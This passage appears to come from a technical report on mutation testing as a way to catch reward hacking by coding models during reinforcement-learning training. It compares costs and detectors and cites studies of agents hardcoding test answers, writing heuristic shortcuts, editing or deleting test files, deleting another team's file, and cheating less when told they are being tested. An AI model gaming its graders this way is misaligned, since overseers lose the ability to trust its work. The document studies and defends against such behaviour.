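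In an earlier NVIDIA report, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), grading 1,024 solutions with 64 parallel workers took 552.4 seconds, or about 35 worker-seconds per solution. Both figures are far above the 2.4 seconds for HumanEval, so the illustration understates the time needed for competition problems.

If a mutant takes as long to test as an average solution, mutation testing takes p × s × m times as long as ordinary grading, whatever the batch size or test time. With 40% of solutions passing (p), all of them selected (s) and 18 mutants each (m), that is 7.2 times as long. On NVIDIA's server, seven minutes of grading would be followed by 51 minutes of mutation testing. Checking only a tenth of the passing solutions would take about five minutes, and testing a single extreme mutant for each of those, instead of 18 mutants, would take 17 seconds.

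The 40% is still an assumption, and the true share may have been lower because NVIDIA's researchers removed problems that another model solved in all eight attempts. On the other hand, the average grading time may understate how long a surviving mutant takes to grade, because a grader has to run every test on a solution that passes but can stop at the first failure on one that doesn't.

For repository tasks, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used 1,024 solutions per step, 64 for each of 16 tasks. Measured test times vary widely. In *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), computing the reward took 10 to 16 seconds per solution on average. Yan and colleagues check each task before training by running the tests twice on the reference patch and twice on an empty patch, which takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task. If a task takes four runs, that is roughly one to two minutes per run, including setup.

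If a training step has 1,024 solutions, 40% of them pass, and each passing solution gets 18 mutants, the step needs 7,373 mutant runs. These take 31 hours in total at 15 seconds per run, or 246 hours at 120 seconds.

Creating sandboxes can take as much time as running the tests. Yan and colleagues measured a median creation time of 4.1 seconds when the machine already had the task's software image and 17.4 seconds when it had to download it. A grader could test all of a candidate's mutants in one sandbox, but files left by one run can change the next result. The Amazon team tested sandbox reuse with deliberately planted leftovers. When they reset only the code repository, 64 of 787 gradings were wrong. When they checked and restored more of the sandbox's state, none were wrong, and the check typically took half a second or less.

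### How much it delays training

Coding agents usually spend much longer writing a solution than the grader spends testing it. In *Dockerless* (2026), an attempt took 2,308 seconds on average, and computing the reward added 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the method. One extra test run would add little to the total time in that setting.

Eighteen runs in a row would matter more. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, where agents had at most 300 seconds per task, the runs would take three to five minutes, about as long as the agent's own work.

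Running the mutants in parallel shortens the wait but uses the same total processor time. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that one extra second per attempt adds 278 worker-hours per million attempts. They work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Running eighteen mutants at 2.4 seconds each on 40% of attempts adds an average of 17 seconds per attempt, or 4,800 worker-hours per million attempts.

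Many training systems keep updating the model while other attempts are still running, which hides only some of the delay. In three of Amazon's production campaigns, the part of the system that updates the model spent 65–78% of its time waiting for data. Yan and colleagues traced which attempts ended these waits and what those attempts had been doing. Running tests accounted for 8–11% of total step time in experiments with one test suite per solution, and for 38% in a campaign with up to two. The setups differed in other ways, so the second suite may not explain the whole gap, but testing was already delaying training before any mutants were added.

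A few very slow runs can cause much of the delay. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that verification is fairly quick on average but sometimes takes much longer. Mutation adds to the slow runs because some edits create endless loops. Li and colleagues stop a program after three times the reference solution's running time, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. Under that rule, one endless loop takes at least as long as four ordinary mutants at 2.4 seconds each.

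Amazon's repository tests had a limit of 1,800 seconds, so a single hanging mutant could occupy a sandbox for half an hour. Basing each mutant's limit on the unchanged candidate's running time uses much less sandbox time.

### What a useful mutant costs

Rule-based mutants are quick to make, but few reveal a gap in the tests. Kiele and colleagues therefore also report the time per verified fault, meaning a mutant that passes the original tests but fails an extended set.

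| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| mutmut, per mutant | 2.4 s | 2.4 s |
| GPT 5.1 Codex Mini, per problem (one mutant) | 29.7 s | 16.4 s |
| mutmut, per verified fault | 54.0 s | 41.9 s |
| GPT 5.1 Codex Mini, per verified fault | 36.6 s | 22.5 s |

The language model takes 7 to 12 times as long per mutant but less time per verified fault, because far more of its mutants succeed. These times exclude the cost of the model's tokens and come from runs on reference solutions. A grader who only wants to know whether the tests reach a candidate's general branch can use one extreme mutant instead.

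A complete pipeline costs even more. *SWE-ABS* costs an average of $2.50 and takes 18.5 minutes per task, using GPT-5 to write at most two mutants and the new tests needed to catch wrong solutions. Generating tests takes 42% of the time, writing mutants 25%, and running tests only 20%. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost $1,250 in total. Applying the same pipeline to all 3,277 passing solutions in the illustration would cost about $8,200 per training step.

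### Ways to save test runs

Mutants in code that no test reaches always survive, so a grader can count them without running them. No test reaches program A's loop, so a single traced run is enough to identify all of the loop's mutants as survivors. But the trace has to be complete. If a test starts a second process that the tracer doesn't follow, code that runs only in that process will look untested.

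For the remaining mutants, the grader can stop at the first failing test, since one failure is enough for a kill. If a mutant fails 10 of 50 tests and the tests run in random order, the first failure comes after about five tests on average. Survivors still need all 50 tests, so stopping early saves little on the weakly tested branches that matter most. It also hides how many tests would have caught each mutant. In program B, for example, it would not reveal that the test for 4 is the only one that kills two of the edits.

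Running only the tests that reach the changed line saves time on survivors too. Only the tests for 4 and 25 reach B's loop, so each mutant there needs two tests instead of six. The saving can be much greater in a project with thousands of tests. The result can be wrong if tests affect one another, for example if a skipped test would have stored a value that a later test reads.

Another method puts all the mutants into one program and uses a switch to choose between them. For edits 4, 5 and 6 to B's loop, it could look like this:

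```python
MUTANT = 0    # 0 runs the original program

start = 3 if MUTANT == 4 else 2
extra = {5: 0, 6: 2}.get(MUTANT, 1)
for d in range(start, isqrt(n) + extra):
    ...
```

In a language such as C++, the program then has to be compiled only once. Python has little to compile, but the grader still avoids starting a new process and loading the same libraries for each mutant. However, the mutants are less isolated, so a crash in one can end the whole batch, and a value saved by one can affect the next. The switches also slow the program slightly.

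Sampling reduces m. If a fraction f of a branch's mutants would survive, the chance that k randomly chosen mutants include at least one survivor is about

1 − (1 − f)^k.

In a branch that no test reaches, every mutant survives (f = 1), so one mutant is enough. If only 10% would survive, a sample of five includes a survivor 41% of the time, and a sample of 18 includes one 85% of the time. Sampling therefore works well for untested branches and badly for small gaps in well-tested ones.

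The grader can take advantage of this difference by first trying an extreme mutant, which raises an error at the start of the general branch. If that mutant survives, the grader can skip the smaller edits, unless other code caught the error. If half of the selected solutions have a branch where the mutant survives this way, the average falls from 18 mutants to 9.5. Always stopping after the extreme mutant cuts the average to one, but misses branches that tests enter without checking properly. For instance, B's loop would pass even though the tests don't constrain its final `True`.

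During training, the model makes 16 or 64 attempts at the same problem, and some of them may be identical once names and formatting are standardized. The grader can therefore also save compute by checking each distinct program only once, a saving that ordinary software doesn't offer.

### How Google limits mutation

Google has used several of these ways to reduce computation in its own development. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a codebase of about two billion lines, on which the company ran more than 500 million tests a day. Computing a mutation score for all of it was infeasible, so Google's system mutates only the code changes that developers send for review.

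Within a change, the system mutates only added or modified lines that at least one test runs. It makes at most one mutant per line and runs only the tests that reach that line. It also skips code that developers rarely want to test, such as log messages and time-outs. In a sample of 5,000 changes, the median number of possible mutants was 820 per change. The limit of one per line reduced the median to 77, and skipping uninteresting code reduced it to 7. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) adds that each project chooses whether to use the system and that developers can't request an analysis of a whole project.

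Two of Google's shortcuts would keep a search from finding unconstrained branches. One is to ignore lines that no test runs. That is reasonable at Google, where reviewers see a separate report of untested lines, but here it would discard every mutant of program A's loop.

The system also avoids mutating cache lookups. One of its rules, illustrated in Go, recognizes an `if` statement that finds a key in a table and returns the stored value. Petrović and colleagues explain that removing such a lookup only makes the program slower. Like the rule for `equals` methods, this rule relies on the code after the shortcut being correct, so the system could skip the whole table in a Go version of program A.

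Google also had a different main constraint, which was developers' limited patience. Its system therefore shows them at most seven mutants per changed file, and the team spent years removing mutants that developers found useless. A training system can process a long list of surviving mutants automatically, so its limits are processor time and delay. Restricting mutation to changed code helps with both only in repository tasks, where the patch is a small part of the program. When the task is to write a short function, the model writes all the code, so the restriction excludes nothing.

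### Where to place the check

A developer can run the check on every passing solution during training, on a random sample of them, or on the reference solutions before training starts. The table compares their processor time over 1,000 steps, using the 18 mutants and 2.4 seconds from the illustration. The last row uses 3,500 problems, the number in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*'s code training set.

| Placement | Programs mutated | Processor time |
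|---|---|---|
| Every step | 3,277 passing solutions per step | 39,300 hours |
| Random sample | 200 passing solutions every tenth step | 240 hours |
| Once per task, before training | 3,500 reference solutions | 42 hours |

Only running the check at every training step can affect the reward of every solution it flags before the model learns from that solution. This is practical for short functions, especially with extreme mutants and a rule that selects which solutions to check. For slow repository tests, checking every solution at every step is hard to justify. If the grader checks only suspicious solutions, the reward of the others still depends on the selection rule, and a model may learn to write special cases that the rule misses.

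Developers can check a random sample of passing solutions on separate machines, without delaying training, to estimate how common unconstrained branches are and whether they are becoming more common. If 5% of a sample of 200 have one, the true share is probably between about 2% and 9%. Sampling is less reliable when these branches are rare. If 1% of passing solutions have one, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them, but at 0.1% the chance falls to 18%. Most solutions are still rewarded without being checked, so sampling can warn developers of a problem but does little to correct individual rewards.

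Checking each task once takes the least compute because the number of checks doesn't grow with the number of attempts. It also lets developers repair weak tests or remove a task before the model attempts it. Amazon ran a very crude version of this check by testing an empty patch, which amounts to deleting the whole reference patch. Even this found two Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests passed with no fix.

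But before training, there are no candidate solutions to mutate. As program A showed, even a perfect score on the reference solution can't reveal a table, cache or fallback that a model adds later.

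## What does mutation find that coverage, held-out tests and model judges miss?

A grader can look for an untested branch more quickly than by mutating it. They can check which lines the tests run, try inputs the model hasn't seen, or ask another model to read the program. Any of these could expose program A, but each has trouble with other programs.

### Code that runs without affecting the grade

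Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. For program A, a grader needs only coverage to find that the general branch is untested. The six tests run none of the branch's four lines, so the code there cannot affect the grade.

Program C has the same table and the same broken loop, but it runs the loop first:

```python
from math import isqrt

TABLE = {1: False, 2: True, 3: True,
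         4: False, 17: True, 25: False}

def general(n):
    for d in range(2, isqrt(n)):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True

def is_prime(n):
    answer = general(n)
    if n in TABLE:
        answer = TABLE[n]
    return answer
```

C and A give the same answer for every n, but in C every test calls `general`, and the tests run three of its four lines. The table then replaces the loop's answer.

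If a grader makes the six earlier edits to `general`, only the mutant with an error at the start of the function is killed, because it makes all six tests fail. The other five survive, although the tests reach all of them. The only line of `general` that never runs is `return False`, which none of the six edits changes. In B, the line that never runs is the final `return True`, which edit 2 does change. The last two rows of the table below follow *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), which reports both the usual mutation score and a kill rate for only the mutants that tests reach.

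| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines inside functions that the tests run | 2 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Mutants that the tests reach | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mutants killed | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Killed ÷ all valid mutants | 0% | 67% | 17% |
| Killed ÷ mutants reached | – | 80% | 17% |

B and C have the same line coverage. Branch coverage is stricter and checks whether the tests have gone both ways at every `if` and loop. It would flag C's `if n in TABLE`, which is never false during the tests. But the last three lines of C could be shortened to `return TABLE.get(n, answer)`, which does the same thing without an `if`. B and C would then have one untried direction each, and branch coverage couldn't distinguish them either.

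A grader who saves time by trying only the error at the start of the branch also misses C. Replacing the result of `general` with `True` and then with `False` exposes C, because `general` is a pseudo-tested method. Switching off the table, as in A, also exposes it.

### Adding coverage and then mutation

*SWE-ABS* measured how much coverage and mutation each contribute when a model writes new tests for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 first wrote extra tests for each task from its issue, reference patch and original tests. The system then found lines related to the patch that the new tests didn't run, and requested tests that would run them. Finally, it generated mutants of the reference patch and requested tests that would reject the incorrect mutants that still passed.

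To evaluate the new tests, the team ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, collected from 30 leaderboard agents. A task counts as strengthened if at least one of these patches fails the new tests.

| Tests added | Tasks strengthened, out of 500 | Average drop in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tests | 190 | 10.34 points |
| With coverage guidance | 198 | 11.30 points |
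| With coverage guidance and mutants | 251 | 14.56 points |

Coverage guidance strengthened 8 more tasks, and the mutants strengthened another 53. This fits the four conditions for a kill, because coverage guidance only helps a test reach the code, while a test written to kill a surviving mutant must also reveal a wrong result.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to coverage because each stage adds tests, and the team didn't try adding the same number of tests without mutants. Simply asking GPT-5 for more tests accounts for 190 of the 251 tasks. The team also found 53 tasks where the new tests were too strict, requiring details of the reference patch that a correct fix could lack, and corrected those tests by hand.

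The complete set of tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, about one in five. The mutants that helped expose these wrong candidates came from reference patches, so the result supports using mutants to improve the grading tests but doesn't show how well mutating the candidates themselves would have worked.

### Held-out tests

The grader hides held-out tests from the model. A program that has memorized the visible tests must therefore use its general branch on the held-out ones. A failure proves that the program is wrong, which a surviving mutant can't do. Held-out tests also don't flag a program with A's table and B's loop, which is correct even though the visible tests never run the loop.

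Held-out tests can miss a wrong branch that is right on most inputs. Of the 94 numbers from 1 to 100 that aren't in the table, A and C get only six wrong, so ten held-out tests drawn at random from those 94 would miss all six about half the time. Between 101 and 1,000, A and C are wrong on only 10 of 900 numbers, and ten random tests would miss them all 89% of the time. Mutating the loop doesn't depend on which inputs are drawn, and it doesn't require any new correct answers.

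Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (*EvilGenie*, 2026) tried held-out tests on real coding agents. They took 154 problems rated "hard" from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each, they held out a random 30% of the tests, up to ten, and left the rest in a file the agent could open. The agent had ten minutes to write a solution and could edit any file in its folder, including the script that ran the tests.

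The team distinguished hardcoded answers from heuristic solutions, which use a structured method that passes many tests but doesn't solve the problem in general. For example, a heuristic solution might search exhaustively when the input is small and return a fixed answer when it is large.

Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning that the checker accepted only one of several valid answers or that some tests contradicted the problem statement. The table gives the rates for both groups.

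| Agent | Problems | Hardcoded answers | Heuristic solution | Honest but wrong | Honest and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 145 unambiguous | 0.7% | 0.7% | 21.4% | 77.2% |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 9 ambiguous | 44.4% | 11.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 145 unambiguous | 2.1% | 20.7% | 35.2% | 42.1% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 9 ambiguous | 33.3% | 22.2% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
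| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 145 unambiguous | 0% | 0% | 37.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 9 ambiguous | 22.2% | 0% | 55.6% | 22.2% |

Gemini also changed the test script on one unambiguous problem and deleted test files on five, though its solutions to those problems were correct.

Across the three agents, hardcoding appeared in 4 of 435 attempts at unambiguous problems and 9 of 27 attempts at ambiguous ones. Part of the gap comes from the ambiguous problems themselves, because an agent can hardly pass without copying the expected answer when that answer is an arbitrary choice among valid ones. The rate for ambiguous problems is also very uncertain because it is based on only nine problems.

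On the unambiguous problems, nine programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Two had hardcoded answers, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Gabor and colleagues count those four as false positives because they were looking for cheating, but a grader who wants correct programs would want to catch them too.

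No program with hardcoded answers passed the held-out tests on an unambiguous problem. But Claude Code wrote six heuristic solutions that passed the visible tests, and three of them also passed the held-out tests. The researchers blame a poor choice of tests in LiveCodeBench. The held-out tests were a random sample of the same list, so they had the same gaps.

Mutation might not have caught those three either, because a fixed answer that happens to fit the tests is constrained but wrong.

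### Judges that read the code

Gabor and colleagues had more success with model judges, and found that held-out tests added very little to them. Each judge received the problem statement and the finished program, but not the tests, and decided whether the program was a legitimate attempt, a heuristic solution or reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the grading). On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed no known case and made one false accusation, calling a legitimate program heuristic because it contained an adjustable parameter.

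Relying on such a judge has good reasons behind it. The judge can detect a table of six stored answers whether the program reads the table before the loop, as A does, or after it, as C does. It can detect that a general rule is missing, as in the Astropy fix that accepts only "NO" and "no", where a mutation tool has no rule to mutate. It may also detect a heuristic solution that passes every test. It needs one model call per program and no mutants or sandboxes.

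The evidence for GPT-5's accuracy is thin, though. The 308 programs from Codex and Claude Code included only 12 cases of reward hacking, and the rates in the table suggest that about four of those were on unambiguous problems. A judge that misses 30% of cases would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The researchers also hand-checked mainly programs that at least one detector had flagged, so their count would omit most cases that every detector missed.

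On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed two cases and made two false accusations. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. Without seeing that test, a judge could easily take the program's odd behavior for an honest mistake.

Judges do worse on longer and messier work. Gabor and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, a research group that tests AI models, of runs by GPT-5. The judge missed 16.7% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. They also cite *ImpossibleBench*, which found judges much less accurate on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench.

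*Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes the hardest test so far, Meta's HackBench. It contains 169 records of research agents at work, typically over a million characters long, and the judge has to find the exact commands the agents used to cheat. The median record has one such command. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an F1 score of 64.88, and all but one of the other models scored below 53. Finding one command among hundreds is much harder than reading a 20-line function, so these scores are more relevant to repository tasks than to programs like C.

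*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into ordinary computer tasks so that a program, rather than a model judge, can detect when an agent uses one. This reliably measures how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but it can't find a lookup table that an agent invents.

### An opinion and a result

The main argument for mutation over a judge is that anyone can reproduce a surviving mutant. If a judge flags C as cheating and someone disagrees, they can reread the code or ask another judge, which may give a different verdict. On the same programs from unambiguous problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases that GPT-5 found. To check the mutation result, a reader can change `return True` to `return False` in `general` and run the six tests, which will all pass.

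The edit can also be independent of any model. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) uses mutmut's fixed rules so that the models under test can't influence the planted faults. Mutation tools ignore comments, while a judge reads text that the model wrote, including comments in which the model may argue that the program is honest or give the judge instructions.

This matters most during training, when a model gets many chances to learn what its judge scores highly. *The Verification Horizon* gives an example from web-page design. When judges scored the source code and fixed screenshots, models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. Judges that scored what happened when someone used the page didn't have this problem.

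Mutation testing has this weakness too. If C also raised an error whenever `general(17)` failed to return True, the tests would kill three of the six mutants instead of one, although the loop would be just as wrong. Switching off the table would still expose the faulty loop.

Mutation also doesn't remove the need for judgment. A person or tool still has to decide which code is the general branch and whether the code where a mutant survived is wrong. A model judge can help by pointing to suspicious code, which the grader can then mutate.

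One of GPT-5's false accusations shows how useful that could be. The problem's tests required a particular number of decimal places for each answer, with no consistent rule. Claude's program calculated the answer and compared it with a list of known results. If the answer was very close to one of them, the program printed the stored version, which had the expected number of digits. This code looks a lot like program C, since both calculate something and then check a list of test answers.

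Mutating the calculation would distinguish the two. In Claude's program, a wrong result would no longer match anything on the list, so the program would print the wrong number and fail the test. In C, the test would still pass because the table supplies the right answer whatever the loop returns. Gabor and colleagues didn't run this experiment, but the outcome follows from the code.

### No direct comparison yet

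Nobody appears to have published a study that runs coverage, held-out tests, a model judge and mutation on the same candidate solutions, though a few studies come close.

Two detectors can give very different rates of reward hacking for the same model. Gabor and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4 on coding tasks prone to reward hacking. The model failed the held-out tests 5% of the time and triggered an automatic classifier 14% of the time. Anthropic released few details of the classifier, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from cases the tests missed and how much from the classifier's false alarms.

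*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) reports both a hidden-test pass rate and a mutation score for agents that use tools to follow a written specification. The pass rate measures how well an agent behaves on tests it wasn't built against, and the mutation score measures how many deliberately broken agents the visible tests catch. The two numbers therefore don't show whether hidden tests or mutation testing is better at detecting a bad agent.

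*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports mutation results from candidate solutions, which are rare. It mutated patches that coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and ran the tests that the agents had written alongside them. It also used tests to sort the patched code into needed and unneeded parts.

| | Needed code | Unneeded code | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants run | 1,725 | 237 | 1,962 |
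| Killed by the agents' tests | 73.2% | 31.2% | 68.1% |

So the agents' tests missed more than two-thirds of the changes to unneeded code. Those tests aren't the grading tests, and the figures don't measure how many patches had a wrong general branch. The results show that mutating candidates from a standard benchmark is practical, at least outside training.

The patches that *SWE-ABS* regraded would allow a direct comparison. Its new tests rejected 2,184 of them and accepted 8,857. A researcher could mutate a sample from each group and count how often the mutation check flags the rejected patches.

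### How often models do this now

The agents in *EvilGenie*'s main comparison date from 2025. Gabor and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a common setup. They found no significant overall trend in reward hacking over time, though it declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. They couldn't rule out that newer models cheat on harder tasks instead, because the problems stayed the same while the models improved.

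More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The scores for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash in this table are from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
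| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Newer models from the same company tend to cheat less, but the margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5). The test also covers much more than hardcoding, so a score of 0.8% doesn't mean that 0.8% of a model's programs contain a lookup table. In one scenario, for example, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using.

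Low cheating rates may also reflect a model's awareness of being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. It did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative. Across that benchmark, which is still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, well above their rates in Gray Swan's test.

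On a separate programming task with a flawed grader, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had tailored some of its optimizations to the inputs used for grading. This tailoring resembles program A much more closely than deleting a shared file does.

The most relevant figure from training comes from *The Verification Horizon*, in which the Qwen Team's automated review found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of its Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at repository tasks. Overfitting here covers code that special-cases sample inputs, expected strings, local file paths or the names of test data.

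Overfitting didn't seem to help attempts pass. Attempts that overfitted passed the grading tests 51.62% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts. The model may have overfitted mostly on tasks it was already failing. Even so, the two rates imply that about 26% of all passing attempts had some overfitting to visible tests. The Qwen Team doesn't report how many of those programs were wrong on other inputs, or how many had a general branch that no test constrained.

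## What should happen to the grade when the general branch proves unconstrained?

A candidate with an unconstrained branch has passed every grading test, and a surviving mutant doesn't show that any of the candidate's answers is wrong. The grader has four main options: add tests and grade again, reduce or withhold the reward, ask a judge or a person to read the code, or run the candidate on inputs generated after the model submitted it.

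### Turning a survivor into a test

A surviving mutant shows a test writer which code to target. The writer can turn an input on which the program and the mutant produce different outputs into a new test, with the reference solution's answer as the expected result.

The input 5 distinguishes program B from the mutant that changes B's final `True` to `False`. B passes a new test with this input and the mutant fails it, so B keeps its full marks and its loop is better tested.

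The same edit to program A leads to the same test, and A passes it too, because its broken loop happens to return the correct answer for 5. The edit that raises the loop's upper bound is more useful, because it leads to a test for 6, which A fails. A grader should therefore turn several surviving mutants into tests before trusting a candidate again.

*SWE-ABS* and *PROBE* use mutants of the reference patch to add tests before looking at any candidate. Each new test has to pass on the reference and fail on the mutant. Li, Xu and colleagues give a model the issue, the reference patch, a surviving mutant and the existing tests. They ask it to work out how the mutant departs from the intended behavior and why the tests miss this, then write a test that uses only the program's public functions. In one scikit-learn task, the original tests used only numbers that give the same result whether rounded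 or truncated, such as 7.2. The new tests added numbers that give different results, such as 7.8.

Showing a model the mutants that survived its tests works well for improving those tests. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, a model wrote tests for four Python programs, five times each, and was then shown the surviving mutants. The tests it added killed an average of 78% of them, with a 95% interval of 59% to 94%.

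That experiment discarded any new test that failed on the unmodified program. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the program under test has no bugs. The experiment's rule would discard the test for 6 if applied to A.

In training, the grader should run each new test on every attempt at the task. If it runs the test only on flagged attempts, a wrong program that the check missed keeps its full reward. The test also has to stay hidden, because a model that sees it can add the tested case, such as 6, to its table without fixing the general branch.

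### Scores after regrading

Both projects used their new tests to regrade patches that agents had submitted to SWE-bench Verified. The number of passing patches for *PROBE* is calculated from the agents' scores.

| | *SWE-ABS* | *PROBE* |
|---|---|---|
| Model used | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
| Agents regraded | 30 | 10 |
| Passing patches rejected | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) | 329 of 3,851 (8.5%) |
| Average drop in score | 14.6 points | 6.6 points (range 4.2 to 9.0) |
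| Score of TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% to 62.2% | 78.8% to 72.4% |

TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code dropped from first to fifth among the agents that *SWE-ABS* regraded. *SWE-ABS* and *PROBE* gave it new scores ten points apart, although both started from the same benchmark and the same original score. *SWE-ABS* used a stronger model and wrote many tests without mutants to guide them, while *PROBE* ended up with 1,014 new tests for only 211 of the 500 tasks. *SWE-ABS* may therefore have caught more wrong patches, but it may also have rejected more correct ones.

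Some evidence suggests that most of the rejections are right. Li, Xu and colleagues examined 66 of their 329 rejected patches and found only one ambiguous case. *SWE-ABS* sorted 100 of its rejected patches by type of error and found that 47 had wrong logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem.

Passing the new tests doesn't prove that a patch is correct either. Li, Xu and colleagues also ran UTBoost, an earlier tool that adds tests to the same benchmark, on the same ten agents. It rejected 129 patches, and only 14 of those were among the 329 that *PROBE* rejected. Either *PROBE*'s tests still accept many wrong patches or many of UTBoost's rejections are mistaken.

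### Tests that reject correct programs

A model that sees the reference patch may write a test for a detail that the task never required. *SWE-ABS* gives an example from pytest, a Python testing tool that crashed when displaying certain binary values. The reference patch fixes the crash with a function that displays values safely, and limits the text to 42 characters. The developer chose that limit instead of the function's default of 240. But one of the new tests enforced the 42-character limit, so a correct fix that kept the default would fail.

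*SWE-ABS* had to correct 53 tasks by hand because of tests like this, even though a model had already reviewed the tests for this fault. Those tasks still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections, so nearly a quarter of the rejections depend on the quality of the corrections. Without those tasks, there are 1,683 rejections and the average drop is 11.2 points.

Equivalent mutants of the reference patch, usually a nuisance, help identify tests that are too strict. Each is a correct program written differently, so it should pass every test. *SWE-ABS* looks for equivalent mutants that fail and has a model loosen the tests responsible.

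*PROBE*'s rewritten versions of the reference patch serve the same purpose, and a language model then screens out other tests tied to the patch. Together, these checks cut the candidate tests by 23%, from 1,316 to 1,014. But renaming variables in the pytest patch would leave its 42-character limit in place, so the bad test would still pass and only the model's screening could catch it.

The same danger arises whenever a model repairs a grader. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's honest success rate was 71.2% without the checks on each repair and 91.2% with them.

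*SWE-ABS* and *PROBE* need a reference patch, first to create the mutants and then to decide what the correct output is. That suits benchmarks built from merged code changes. For a task with only a description and some tests, a surviving mutant still shows where the tests are weak, but someone has to work out the correct output.

### Reducing the reward

A penalty needs no reference solution and no new tests. It also takes effect immediately, before training can reinforce a bad habit.

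Suppose a grader withholds the reward whenever a non-equivalent mutant of the general branch survives. Program B then gets no reward, because the tests don't include 5. If the model deletes B's cache, the same six tests kill all six mutants and the program gets the full reward. The two versions return the same answer for every n, so B would lose its reward only because of a gap in the tests.

A narrower rule could withhold the reward only if an error inserted at the start of the general branch survives. This spares B, but it penalizes the correct table of month lengths, whose final `return 0` no valid input can reach, and a correct program that combines A's table with B's loop. As the earlier calculation showed, if most passing candidates are correct, most of the penalized ones may be too.

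Code that special-cases the tested inputs may seldom have a correct general branch, though. For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 174,000 attempts by the model Qwen3-8B at programming-contest problems. In the part of the data where the model couldn't edit the tests, about 20,800 attempts contained a shortcut such as stored outputs, and only 150 of those passed a separate set of hidden tests. However, the prompt had told the model that printing the expected outputs would count as success and that a general algorithm wasn't required. A model that had tried to solve the problems might have written correct general code alongside its special cases more often.

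No one appears to have published a trial that penalizes surviving mutants, but there are two trials of penalties based on other detectors.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 120 steps with a detector that reads the model's internal activity while it writes code. The reward was

R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score from 0 (honest) to 1 (cheating), and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table shows one of their training setups, with results on problems that weren't used for training.

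| λ | Reward for a passing cheat with ψ = 1 | Cheating among passing attempts | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

An honest attempt that fails earns 0 if the detector gives it a score of 0. With λ at 0.5, a detected cheat still earns more than 0, and the penalty had almost no effect on cheating. With λ at 1, which amounts to withholding the reward, a detected cheat also earns 0. At that setting cheating fell more slowly, but it reached zero when the team continued training past step 260.

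In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), smaller penalties were enough to curb cheating. Models solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by changing the puzzle or the code that checked the answer. Without a penalty, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 80–90% of attempts at its peak. Deducting 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a cheat kept the rate below 20%, and the share of puzzles solved correctly recovered. The model could probably learn to earn the full reward honestly on most of these puzzles, whereas Qwen3-8B could seldom solve the contest problems.

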